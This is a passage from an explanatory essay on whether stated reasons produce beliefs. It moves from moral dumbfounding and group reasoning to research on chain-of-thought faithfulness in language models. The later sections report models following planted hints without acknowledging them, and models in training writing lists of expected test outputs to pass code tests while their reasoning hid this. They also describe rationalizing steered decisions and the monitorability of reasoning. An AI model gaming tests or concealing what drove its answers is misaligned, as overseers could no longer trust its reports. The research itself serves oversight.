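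The stricter standard may classify too many people as dumbfounded. Someone could object to Julie and Mark because sex between siblings damages families, and see no conflict with enjoying rugby. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely on such a narrower principle. A reason can also influence someone who doesn't think to write it down, as when the woman judged that her brother was angry but didn't mention his face.

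Further studies have found similar rates without settling what the dumbfounded answer means. When McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, gave people the task on a computer, 16% to 20% admitted they had no reason. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found the same response in China, India, and a mostly Middle Eastern and North African sample. In India, 18% of 181 people gave it about Julie and Mark, but 26% gave it about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. It is hard to believe that so many people could think of nothing wrong with killing him, so some may have meant that they had no answer to the argument they had just seen on the screen defending the act.

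People may also be judging something other than what the researcher asks about. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less likely to be dumbfounded when justifying a judgement of someone's character than when justifying their condemnation of that person's harmless but offensive act. Even if an interviewer shows that Julie and Mark did no harm, their decision may still have been unwise, and it may still be evidence about their character.

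### Stubbornness and other good reasons

A person with several good reasons for a belief should keep it after losing one of them. Suppose an investor puts the odds that a company will fail at 1 to 4. She then learns three independent facts, each four times as likely if the company is going to fail as if it is not. Each fact multiplies the odds by 4, which brings them to 16 to 1. The table shows what should happen if a critic proves that some of these supposed facts are false and were never evidence either way.

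| Facts refuted | Odds that the company will fail | Confidence that it will fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | About 94% |
| One | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| All three | 1 to 4 | 20% |

If she mentions only one fact and the critic refutes it, she should still be 80% confident. The critic may think she is being stubborn, especially if she then brings up a second fact, because Barry would also answer a refutation with a new reason. But her confidence should fall with each refutation, while Barry's will not.

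A critic can make this easier to see by asking someone at the start for all their reasons and how confident they would be without each one. Anna might say that without her marks she would have no idea what grade to expect. If she loses the marks and still confidently expects an A, either she was wrong about what her belief was based on or she is being stubborn.

Some reasons also remain good after an attempted refutation because they don't depend on the facts of one case. We can condemn a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, because he could have killed someone. Several students in the interviews by Royzman and colleagues said that Julie and Mark could have been harmed, which the claim that nobody was harmed doesn't refute. Others thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. When the researchers asked such people why, about 71% pointed to bad consequences in general.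 Someone who supports a rule against incest because it protects families can consistently apply it to a couple who happened to avoid harm.

A belief can also rest on good grounds that the person cannot describe, such as a skilled reading of someone's face. So a belief that survives the refutation of its stated reason may still be justified, and that reason may still have influenced it. To show that the reason had no influence, a critic would have to rule out the person's other reasons and check whether their confidence had fallen at all.

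### Reasons and moral decisions

In their chapter *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, Mercier and Sperber discuss whether even good arguments are powerless against moral intuitions. If such arguments are powerless, public argument will do little to correct moral beliefs, however well people reason about other things.

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in moral dilemmas, then showed them reasons for the option they had chosen, reasons for the other option, or both. Those who saw only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than those who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was small. Most people kept their first choice whichever reasons they read. Participants also rated reasons for their own choice more favourably than reasons for the other option.

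These results show that new opposing reasons seldom change a moral decision, but not what happens when someone's own reason is refuted. The researchers provided the reasons, so a participant might read a good argument for the other option that didn't address her own reason. Keeping a decision can also be sensible, since moral dilemmas usually have strong reasons on both sides.

People who become more confident after reading arguments for both sides are harder to defend. In research on political issues, Stanley and other psychologists found that participants who kept their position often became more confident in it. They rated the reasons for their own side more highly, even after the researchers controlled for how new the reasons were to them and how much they said they already knew. A person could reasonably become more confident after discovering that the other side's arguments were weak.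 But if people on both sides become more confident after reading the same material, at least some of them are misjudging it.

Moral judgements change, but often for no apparent reason. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* asked people about the same dilemmas on three occasions. Those who changed their answer between the first and second were more likely than others to change it again by the third. People who said they had thought more about a dilemma, or discussed it with someone, accounted for only a small part of the change. So a critic who sees someone's judgement change after an argument needs to know how often such judgements change without one.

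Reasons have some effect on moral judgement. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that people respond more to moral norms when they think about why they are making a choice. This counts against the view that people think of reasons only after intuition has determined their judgement.

### Conspiracy theories and a patient opponent

Many researchers have assumed that conspiracy theories meet psychological needs, such as a need for certainty or control, and that evidence therefore has little effect on believers. If so, the evidence believers offer would be like Barry's marks, a stated reason that doesn't cause the belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change these beliefs had failed because the counterevidence was too general.

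Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued with them for three rounds, responding to their specific evidence. A comparison group talked with it about an unrelated topic. The paper reported that the debunking conversations lowered belief by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

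These figures may need revising. The paper reports 2,190 conspiracy believers. In September 2026, a new version of the study's public dataset, *Data from* (2024), added a file labelled as correction data and gave the number in the main analyses as 2,044.

A drop of 20% would take someone who was 80% sure of a theory to 64%, and most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Because the 20% is an average, almost everyone may have become a little less sure, or some may have given up the belief while others stayed just as sure. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* quotes the psychologist Robbie Sutton, who considers the study an important step but thinks the needs that drew people to these theories remain.

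The result is evidence against the view that evidence has no influence on these beliefs. It is weaker support for the claim that people held them because of the evidence they cited. The AI could offer other evidence against the theory as well as rebut what the believer had said, and this could make someone less confident even if their stated reason had never mattered. A better test would have the AI refute evidence that one group of believers had cited and, for a second group, equally weak evidence that they had never mentioned. If stated reasons help sustain beliefs, the first group's beliefs should change more.

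Follow-up studies have mostly asked why the conversations work. In the 2025 preprint *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. The effect survived most of the changes, and they credit the facts in the AI's arguments. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI, which made no detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5.

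Boissin and colleagues had no comparison group that talked about something else, and they included only people who started out at least 50% confident. Some of these people had probably given an unusually high first rating and would have given a lower one the second time anyway. The 10-point drop may therefore overstate the arguments' effect.

Researchers have also found the effect for beliefs that might seem harder to change. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report it for conspiracy theories with deep ties to religious and ethnic prejudice. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, report it for conspiracy theories about health, although in that study it helped if people did not see the chatbot as an AI.

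The source of an argument can also affect whether it persuades. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT argued for the consensus of economists in conversations with people who had got economic questions wrong. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Being less persuaded is reasonable if they could not check its claims, but it also means that a good refutation may fail because of its source.

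Two differences between the studies may explain their different results. People who believe a conspiracy theory may never have heard a rebuttal of their evidence, whereas most people can already think of reasons on both sides of a moral dilemma. The AI also responded to what each person had said, while Stanley and colleagues gave people ready-made reasons. We should therefore be careful about using either result to predict what will happen when someone refutes Dana's excuses for keeping the $20.

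### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) tested the prediction about other people's arguments in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave people short logic problems and asked them to explain their answers. In one problem, a shop sold apples and other products, and none of the apples were organic. It follows that some of the shop's fruit is not organic, but it doesn't follow that all of its fruit is non-organic, since the shop might sell other fruit that is organic.

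The participants then evaluated other people's answers and arguments. In one case, using a trick like those in the choice blindness experiments, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as someone else's and told the participant they had given a different answer. Some people noticed. Of those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier.

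People might have rejected their own argument only because it conflicted with the answer they now thought was theirs. But they were more likely to reject it if its conclusion was wrong than if it was right, which loyalty to an answer alone doesn't explain. They seem to have noticed mistakes that they had missed when they thought of the argument as their own.

This supports the idea that other people can find faults we overlook. It also suggests that a person could check a belief alone by writing down the argument for it and imagining that a rival had sent it, instead of asking what caused the belief. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because its participants actually believed the argument was someone else's.

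### Groups and individuals

If people are better at judging other people's arguments than their own, groups should solve reasoning problems that their members can't solve alone. Moshman and Geil (1998) tested this in *Collaborative Reasoning* with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is false: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

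Most people choose the E, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could, because the rule doesn't say that only vowels have even numbers behind them. Moshman and Geil found that 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

Groups could do somewhat better just by adopting the answer of a member who had solved the problem. If each student has a 9% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one of five will is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%, and for six about 43%. The groups did much better than this, so some probably worked out an answer that no member would have reached alone. There were only 20 groups, though, so the 75% is a rough estimate.

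The puzzle suits discussion because, as with the bat and ball problem, anyone can check the argument for the right answer. Once someone explains why the 4 card is useless, a student who chose it can see the reason for herself. Moral and political questions rarely have such an argument, so a group discussing them may follow its most confident member or the majority.

### When discussion fails

Discussion can make people more extreme if they agree to begin with. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together small groups of mostly liberal people from Boulder, Colorado, and separate groups of mostly conservative people from Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were generally more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even when they gave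 their opinions anonymously. Members of each group also agreed with one another more.

A group can become more extreme even if every member reasons sensibly about what they hear. If five people each know a different good argument for the same conclusion, all of them will know five after the discussion and have reason to be more confident. But a group in the other city will have collected arguments for the opposite conclusion. Both groups will be overconfident if they forget that the arguments they heard were one-sided, like someone who does a biased search for evidence and thinks it was neutral.

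Groups may also fail to discuss what only one member knows. In an experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985), groups of four chose between candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his strengths among the members, so that each saw only a few of them, most groups chose someone else. The members could have identified him by pooling what they knew, but they mainly discussed what they all already knew.

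Adding more critics helps only if they don't all miss the same flaws. Suppose each of five critics has a 60% chance of noticing a flaw in an argument. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice it about 99% of the time. But if a shared prejudice hides a third of all flaws from everyone, even a hundred critics will find at most two thirds of them.

The interviews about Julie and Mark show that a critic can also lead people to withdraw good reasons. Before the interviewer argued with them, 17 of the students who disapproved gave reasons that his claim of harmlessness could not refute, such as the risk the couple had taken. Afterwards, 15 of the 17 withdrew at least one of these reasons. They still disapproved, so he had left their belief uncorrected and made it harder to find out what it rested on.

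## Whether an AI model's stated reasoning produced its answer

Because a language model writes its reasons down before it answers, researchers can remove a reason, or replace it with a false one, and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask the model the same question hundreds of times and measure what happens inside it as it writes. The interviewer who argued with students about Julie and Mark could challenge a student's reason, but he couldn't remove or replace it to see whether her verdict changed.

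A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token through a long calculation on all the text so far, including the user's prompt and everything the model has already written. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

The model still has access to the prompt when it produces its answer, so the answer can depend on the prompt directly and not on the written reasoning. For example, a model asked which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars may have learned during training that it is carbon dioxide. It may write four sentences about planets and then give the answer it would have given without them. If asked for 4,738 × 629, however, the model may be unable to do the whole multiplication internally. In that case it has to write down intermediate results, and its answer depends on them.

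Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. We can ask whether reasoning is faithful without deciding whether a model has beliefs or can be justified in them. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for whether the steps are correct and follow from one another, so a perfect proof would count as faithful even if it had no effect on the model's answer.

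### Three conditions

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines faithful reasoning by three conditions. In faithful reasoning, information from the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought and does not bypass it.

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
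- **Completeness:** once we know the reasoning, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the information that the prompt adds.
- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so changing the reasoning would change the answer.

Suppose a model's reasoning narrows the answer to argon or neon and leaves the two equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. The prompt also mentions that a professor favours argon, and the model answers "argon" because of this. The reasoning is not sufficient, since it didn't settle the answer, and it is not complete, since the prompt supplied the missing bit.

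Now suppose the reasoning argues for argon to the end, but the model would have answered "argon" even if the reasoning had argued for neon. The reasoning is sufficient but not necessary. To discover this, we would have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changed, because reading it would not be enough.

Taken literally, the conditions miss an important kind of unfaithfulness, because they concern how the answer depends on the reasoning but not what produced the reasoning. The professor's remark might lead the model to write a bad argument for argon. All three conditions would hold if that argument settled the answer, the prompt added nothing further, and a different argument would have led to a different answer. Yet the reasoning would never mention the remark that made the model argue for argon. Dana's reasoning about the $20 was similar, because her wish affected which arguments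 she accepted.

### Hint tests

Researchers can look for hidden influences of this kind by adding one themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer. The cues changed models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*.

In a hypothetical hint test, a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to a wrong option. It switches to the hinted option on 40 questions. In its stated reasoning, it gives the hint as a reason for 10 of those 40 answers, so its faithfulness score is 10 / 40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected the answers.

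The score can be wrong if the model sometimes changes its answer at random. Suppose it would have switched on 8 of the 40 questions without any hint, and its reasoning on those 8 doesn't mention the hint. The hint then caused only 32 switches, and the score should be 10 / 32, or about 31%. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) collected up to 500 answers to each question with each hint, and up to 500 without one, to compare how often a model chose an option with and without the hint instead of relying on a single switch.

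If a model follows a hint without mentioning it, its stated reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer. The steps it does state may still have contributed. The model may have ruled out two of the four options by sound chemistry and used the hint only to choose between the other two. Its reasoning would then be like the explanation of the manager who truthfully cited an applicant's references but not her good looks. Or the model may have made up every step to fit the hinted answer, and a hint test would give the same result.

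Chen and colleagues ran the best-known hint test in 2025. Young reports that they used six kinds of hint, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of a complete one.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The test used 300 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 cases in which a hint in the text had changed the answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little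 of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Because researchers planted the hints, the score also does not show how often ordinary reasoning leaves something out.

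Whether a model acknowledges a hint also seems to depend on what the hint suggests. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Users may see less than these scores suggest, because many models write their reasoning separately from the answer they present. Young searched both for words connected with the hint and found them, on average, in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, so the omission may have nothing to do with the hint.

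### Judges who disagree

When researchers have thousands of cases, they usually use software to decide whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges a hint. Young's companion paper *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three automated methods on the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. The second began with the same search and sent the cases where it found none to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify every case and found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

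The disagreement depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A tag in the prompt lists this as the correct answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
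| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

On the professor hints, the two judges agreed in 56.5% of cases, hardly better than the 54% or so expected if each had said "yes" just as often but at random. In 883 cases only the word search and panel found an acknowledgement, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

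The judges used different criteria for what counts as acknowledging the hint. Suppose one chain of thought begins "The professor thinks it's argon, but I'll work it out myself" and then argues for argon, while another reads "The professor is an expert, so I'll go with argon." A word search counts both as acknowledgements. Claude Sonnet 4 had instructions to count the hint only if the reasoning depended on it, so it should accept the second and reject the first. If the hint did change the answer, the first chain mentions the real cause but misdescribes its role, like a man who remembers the word pair but insists that it didn't affect his choice of Tide.

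The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 according to the word search and panel but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young doesn't claim that any judge is right and didn't check them against human readers. So when two studies with different judges report 40% and 70%, we can't tell whether the models differ.

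### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

Hint tests don't show whether the written steps affect the answer. To test this, researchers change the steps while keeping the prompt the same, the kind of intervention McCain uses to define a cause. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced several such tests that other researchers still use.

| Test | What researchers do to the reasoning | What it suggests if the answer stays the same |
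|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off and ask for the answer | The model didn't need the missing steps |
| Adding mistakes | Insert an error | The model didn't follow the faulty step |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with meaningless text | The model didn't need the content of the steps |
| Paraphrasing | Reword it without changing the meaning | The answer doesn't depend on a code hidden in the wording |

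Lanham and colleagues found that models relied on their reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. When they paraphrased the reasoning, they found no sign that hidden codes were an important source of the models' accuracy. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) applied all four tests to two models that answer questions about sound. The models' answers stayed almost the same when the researchers paraphrased the reasoning, but changed much more often when they cut it, added errors or replaced it with dummy text. The two models apparently used the content of their reasoning.

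In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) used an extreme form of early answering on 100 grade-school maths problems. Each model solved each problem step by step, then answered it again with no reasoning. Mehta counts the reasoning as faithful when the two answers differ, which happened 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash.

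This measure has the same fault as the simple test for causes, which would wrongly rule out Barry's marks as a cause when his marks and his hope are each enough on their own. A model may follow its written steps even if it could have reached the same answer without them. Mehta acknowledges that the measure shows whether a model needed its reasoning, not whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

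The figures may also be unreliable. When Mehta collected five step-by-step solutions to each problem instead of one, the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 27% to 89%. The model produced the solutions the same way in both cases, so the average share that differed from the direct answer should have stayed about the same.

Jia and colleagues tried to check such measures against a hint test, using two models and only the questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so a good measure of necessity should have rated Qwen3-8B higher. One measure blocked the model's access to its reasoning as it answered and recorded how much the probabilities of the different answers changed. They changed less for Qwen3-8B, the opposite of what Jia and colleagues expected. Another measure,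 which estimated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each token of the reasoning, ranked the two models as expected. But with only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

### Easy and hard questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, designed a test that makes it harder for a model to start again from the question. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put a mistake into one step, deleted the later steps and had the model continue. The model could ignore the mistake, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

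The questions were grade-school maths problems, exam questions from MMLU, and difficult reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often a model followed the mistake to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy on the same kind of question in brackets.

| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
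| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, the written reasoning affected the answer more on questions that were harder for them. On easy questions, they usually reached the right answer even when a step in the reasoning had been corrupted.

The type of mistake might explain the difference, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the maths problems but inserted false statements into the others. To test this, they also put false statements into the maths problems, and Gemma followed these only 6.5% of the time. When they changed numbers in a hard set of arithmetic problems, Gemma followed the changed numbers 64.5% of the time. The pattern also held among exam questions in the same format, where Gemma followed 7.5% of the mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% of those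 in a subject called global facts.

The DeepSeek model's results are harder to interpret. It had further training in step-by-step reasoning and followed far fewer mistakes, although its normal accuracy was often lower. It may have been checking its steps more carefully. If so, the low rate of followed mistakes doesn't mean that the model ignored its reasoning, since a model that writes "wait, that should be 3" has used the faulty step.

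Jia and Mu used an automated judge to separate the models that ignored a mistake from those that corrected it. Among continuations that hadn't followed the mistake, the share the judge classified as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on which of four sets of instructions the judge was given.

Whether a model followed the mistake was much easier to judge. Two people who read 500 continuations agreed on this every time, and their verdicts matched the study's labels in 96.2% of cases. However, they thought the study had counted too many errors on the hard puzzles. In a random part of the sample, they put the rate for these puzzles at 24% instead of 44%, still higher than their 15% for exam questions and 0% for school maths. Jia and Mu tested only fairly small models, so the pattern may differ in the largest ones.

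Other studies support the same conclusion. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), researchers asked models questions in many languages. On knowledge questions, adding mistakes to the reasoning or rewording it affected the answers more in languages with less available text and data. The pattern was less clear when the researchers cut the reasoning short. Models presumably have more trouble recalling facts in languages they have seen less of, so they rely more on what they have written.

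Whether a model can hide its use of a hint also depends on how hard the hint is to work out. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), eleven models received hints in the form of puzzles, such as an arithmetic expression whose value gave away the answer. A model that can't solve the puzzle internally has to write out the working, which reveals that it is using the hint. But the models also tended to write out the working when they didn't need to. The researchers suspect that training has made this a habit.

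### Comparing the text with what happens inside the model

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model before it appears in the text. They train a probe, a small program, to predict the model's final answer from the numbers the model computes as it writes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They also interrupted the reasoning at various points to make the model answer at once, and had another model read the text so far and report whether that text indicated an answer.

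On MMLU questions, the probe and the interruptions often revealed the final answer near the beginning of the reasoning, long before a reader could have found it in the text. On the graduate-level questions from GPQA, the answer emerged gradually both inside the model and in the text. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader became more accurate, where 0 means that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

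Reasoning is "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in its text after it has become confident of its answer. But not all hesitation was performative. Passages where a model backtracked or expressed a sudden realization occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe also detected a large change.

However, a probe that seems to find a model's final answer may have found only the next word the model will write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model about to write an option's name must already represent that name internally. They probed a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, just before it named an option that it would later reject. The probe could identify the option the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

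This objection is weaker against the results on exam questions. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on such questions with a probe that covered the whole chain of thought so far, and the final answer was easier to detect than the next option. Boppana and colleagues also didn't rely on the probe alone, since the models gave the same answer when interrupted.

The timing of a decision also seems to vary between tasks. *Why2Speak* (2026) finds that a model choosing between acting and abstaining forms its decision late in its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues studied models deciding whether to use a tool, such as a program they can call. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning.

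Esakkiraja and colleagues then shifted a model's internal activity in the direction associated with the opposite decision. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the task, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision, much like the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen. Like the card trick, the intervention is artificial, so it shows that a model can rationalize a decision but not how often this normally happens.

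Even if a model reaches its answer early, its later reasoning may help sustain that answer, just as Barry's marks could come to sustain a belief that began with hope. To show that the later steps don't affect the answer, researchers would have to insert a serious objection into them and find that the model still gave the same answer.

### How unfaithful reasoning arises

A model can learn to ignore its own reasoning without anything like a motive to deceive. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, demonstrated this by training very small models on sums with one written step, such as:

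2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

(The answer is 96, not −1, because the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like hours on a clock.) A model can get the answer from the written step, 18 − 19, or skip that step and calculate the answer from the original sum. On perfect examples, both methods always give the right answer, so nothing in the data favours either.

In some of the training examples, Wang and colleagues then replaced either the first number in the written step or a number in the original sum with a random one, but kept the correct final answer. Suppose they corrupt 30% of the steps and 1% of the sums. A model that follows the written step will be right about 70% of the time, compared with about 99% for one that ignores the step and works from the sum. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it favours ignoring the step. The model still writes the step because the examples contain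 one.

Wang and colleagues tested which method a model had learned by changing the number in its written step and checking whether its answer changed. With little corruption, models followed the step, even when skipping it would have been slightly more accurate. Beyond a certain level of corruption, they switched fairly abruptly to working from the original sum. The researchers attribute the delay in switching to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer from the written step takes one operation and getting it from the original sum takes two. When they made the original sum longer, unfaithfulness fell. This fits the finding that larger models rely more on their reasoning when a question is hard to answer without it.

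During training, some models first learned to follow the step, then mixed following it with skipping it, and ended up skipping it. Their uncertainty about the answer rose temporarily in the middle period, when the step and the original sum could lead to different answers.

These models are tiny, and a single step of arithmetic is much simpler than ordinary reasoning. The experiment shows how unreliable written steps could produce unfaithful reasoning, but it doesn't show that this happened in any commercial model. However, the text that companies use for training contains many explanations with a wrong step and a right conclusion.

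Later stages of training may add another cause. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and developers reward the good ones. If they check only the final answer, nothing encourages the model to mention how it got there. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Over training, the model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned it. Young reports a similar result from Chen and colleagues, whose models learned to exploit hints for reward but acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

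The same thing happened when Jia and colleagues rewarded models for repairing faulty programs. The models could see the tests that their repairs had to pass, and often just wrote a list of the expected outputs. The models' reasoning almost never included the list, and could read like a genuine search for the fault. Changing the training method made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning.

This can happen even when the training includes no hints. Jia and colleagues also trained a model on ordinary maths problems and gave it wrong hints only when they tested it. The longer they had trained it, the less often it mentioned the hints it followed.

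## When an AI answer depends on its stated reasoning being the real one

A model's stated reasoning may not have produced its answer, and whether that matters depends on what people want the reasoning for. A mathematician may want a valid proof, a recruiter may want advice about an applicant, and a safety team may want to know what a model is trying to do.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that only some of the proofs have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If a proof passes this check, it doesn't matter whether the model found it by insight, by trial and error or by working backwards from the conclusion.

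The computer checks only the formal version, so a person still has to confirm that this version states the same theorem as the manuscript. The check also doesn't show that the theorem is new or important. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a formal proof, so the rest need human readers. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A reader can find a sign error on the page without knowing how the model arrived at the proof.

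Someone who can't follow an unchecked manuscript has to rely on how often the model's other proofs have turned out to be right. A reliabilist would ask for this kind of evidence, and it doesn't depend on what the model wrote about its methods. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. An inaccurate summary wouldn't weaken the support for the theorem, but it could mislead a mathematician who hoped to learn how to find such proofs.

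The origin of a proof still matters for giving credit. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI would misrepresent how it was produced.

### Advice about a job applicant

Suppose a recruiter asks a model whether to interview Maria for a job managing a warehouse. The model advises against it because Maria has managed only small teams. The recruiter can confirm this from Maria's CV and can see that it is relevant. But she can't check whether it outweighs Maria's ten years in logistics, because that is the judgement she wanted the model to make. Maria's surname could have decided how the model weighed the two without appearing in its stated reasoning.

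*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about medicine and law. A model might justify a diagnosis with sensible medical reasoning when it actually relied on a misleading pattern in its training data, or give a plausible legal argument that hides a bias.

Unlike Jim's colleagues on the hiring committee, the recruiter can submit Maria's application 200 times, half of them under a different surname. If the model recommends an interview 45 times out of 100 under the real name and 70 times under the other, the name is affecting its advice, whether or not its reasoning mentions it. But this test detects only the influences she thinks of, and the model might also be reacting to Maria's address or the layout of her CV. Faithful reasoning would reveal influences she had not thought to test.

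### Whether partly faithful reasoning explains anything

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it by other means. To count as a faithful explanation, they say, it must meet four requirements:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer really comes from the reasoning.
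- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes every important cause of the answer.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Soundness seems out of place among the four requirements. If an error in a model's reasoning leads it to a wrong answer, the reasoning still accurately shows where the answer came from. For this reason, Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness is not strictly required, although they also describe the four requirements as jointly necessary.

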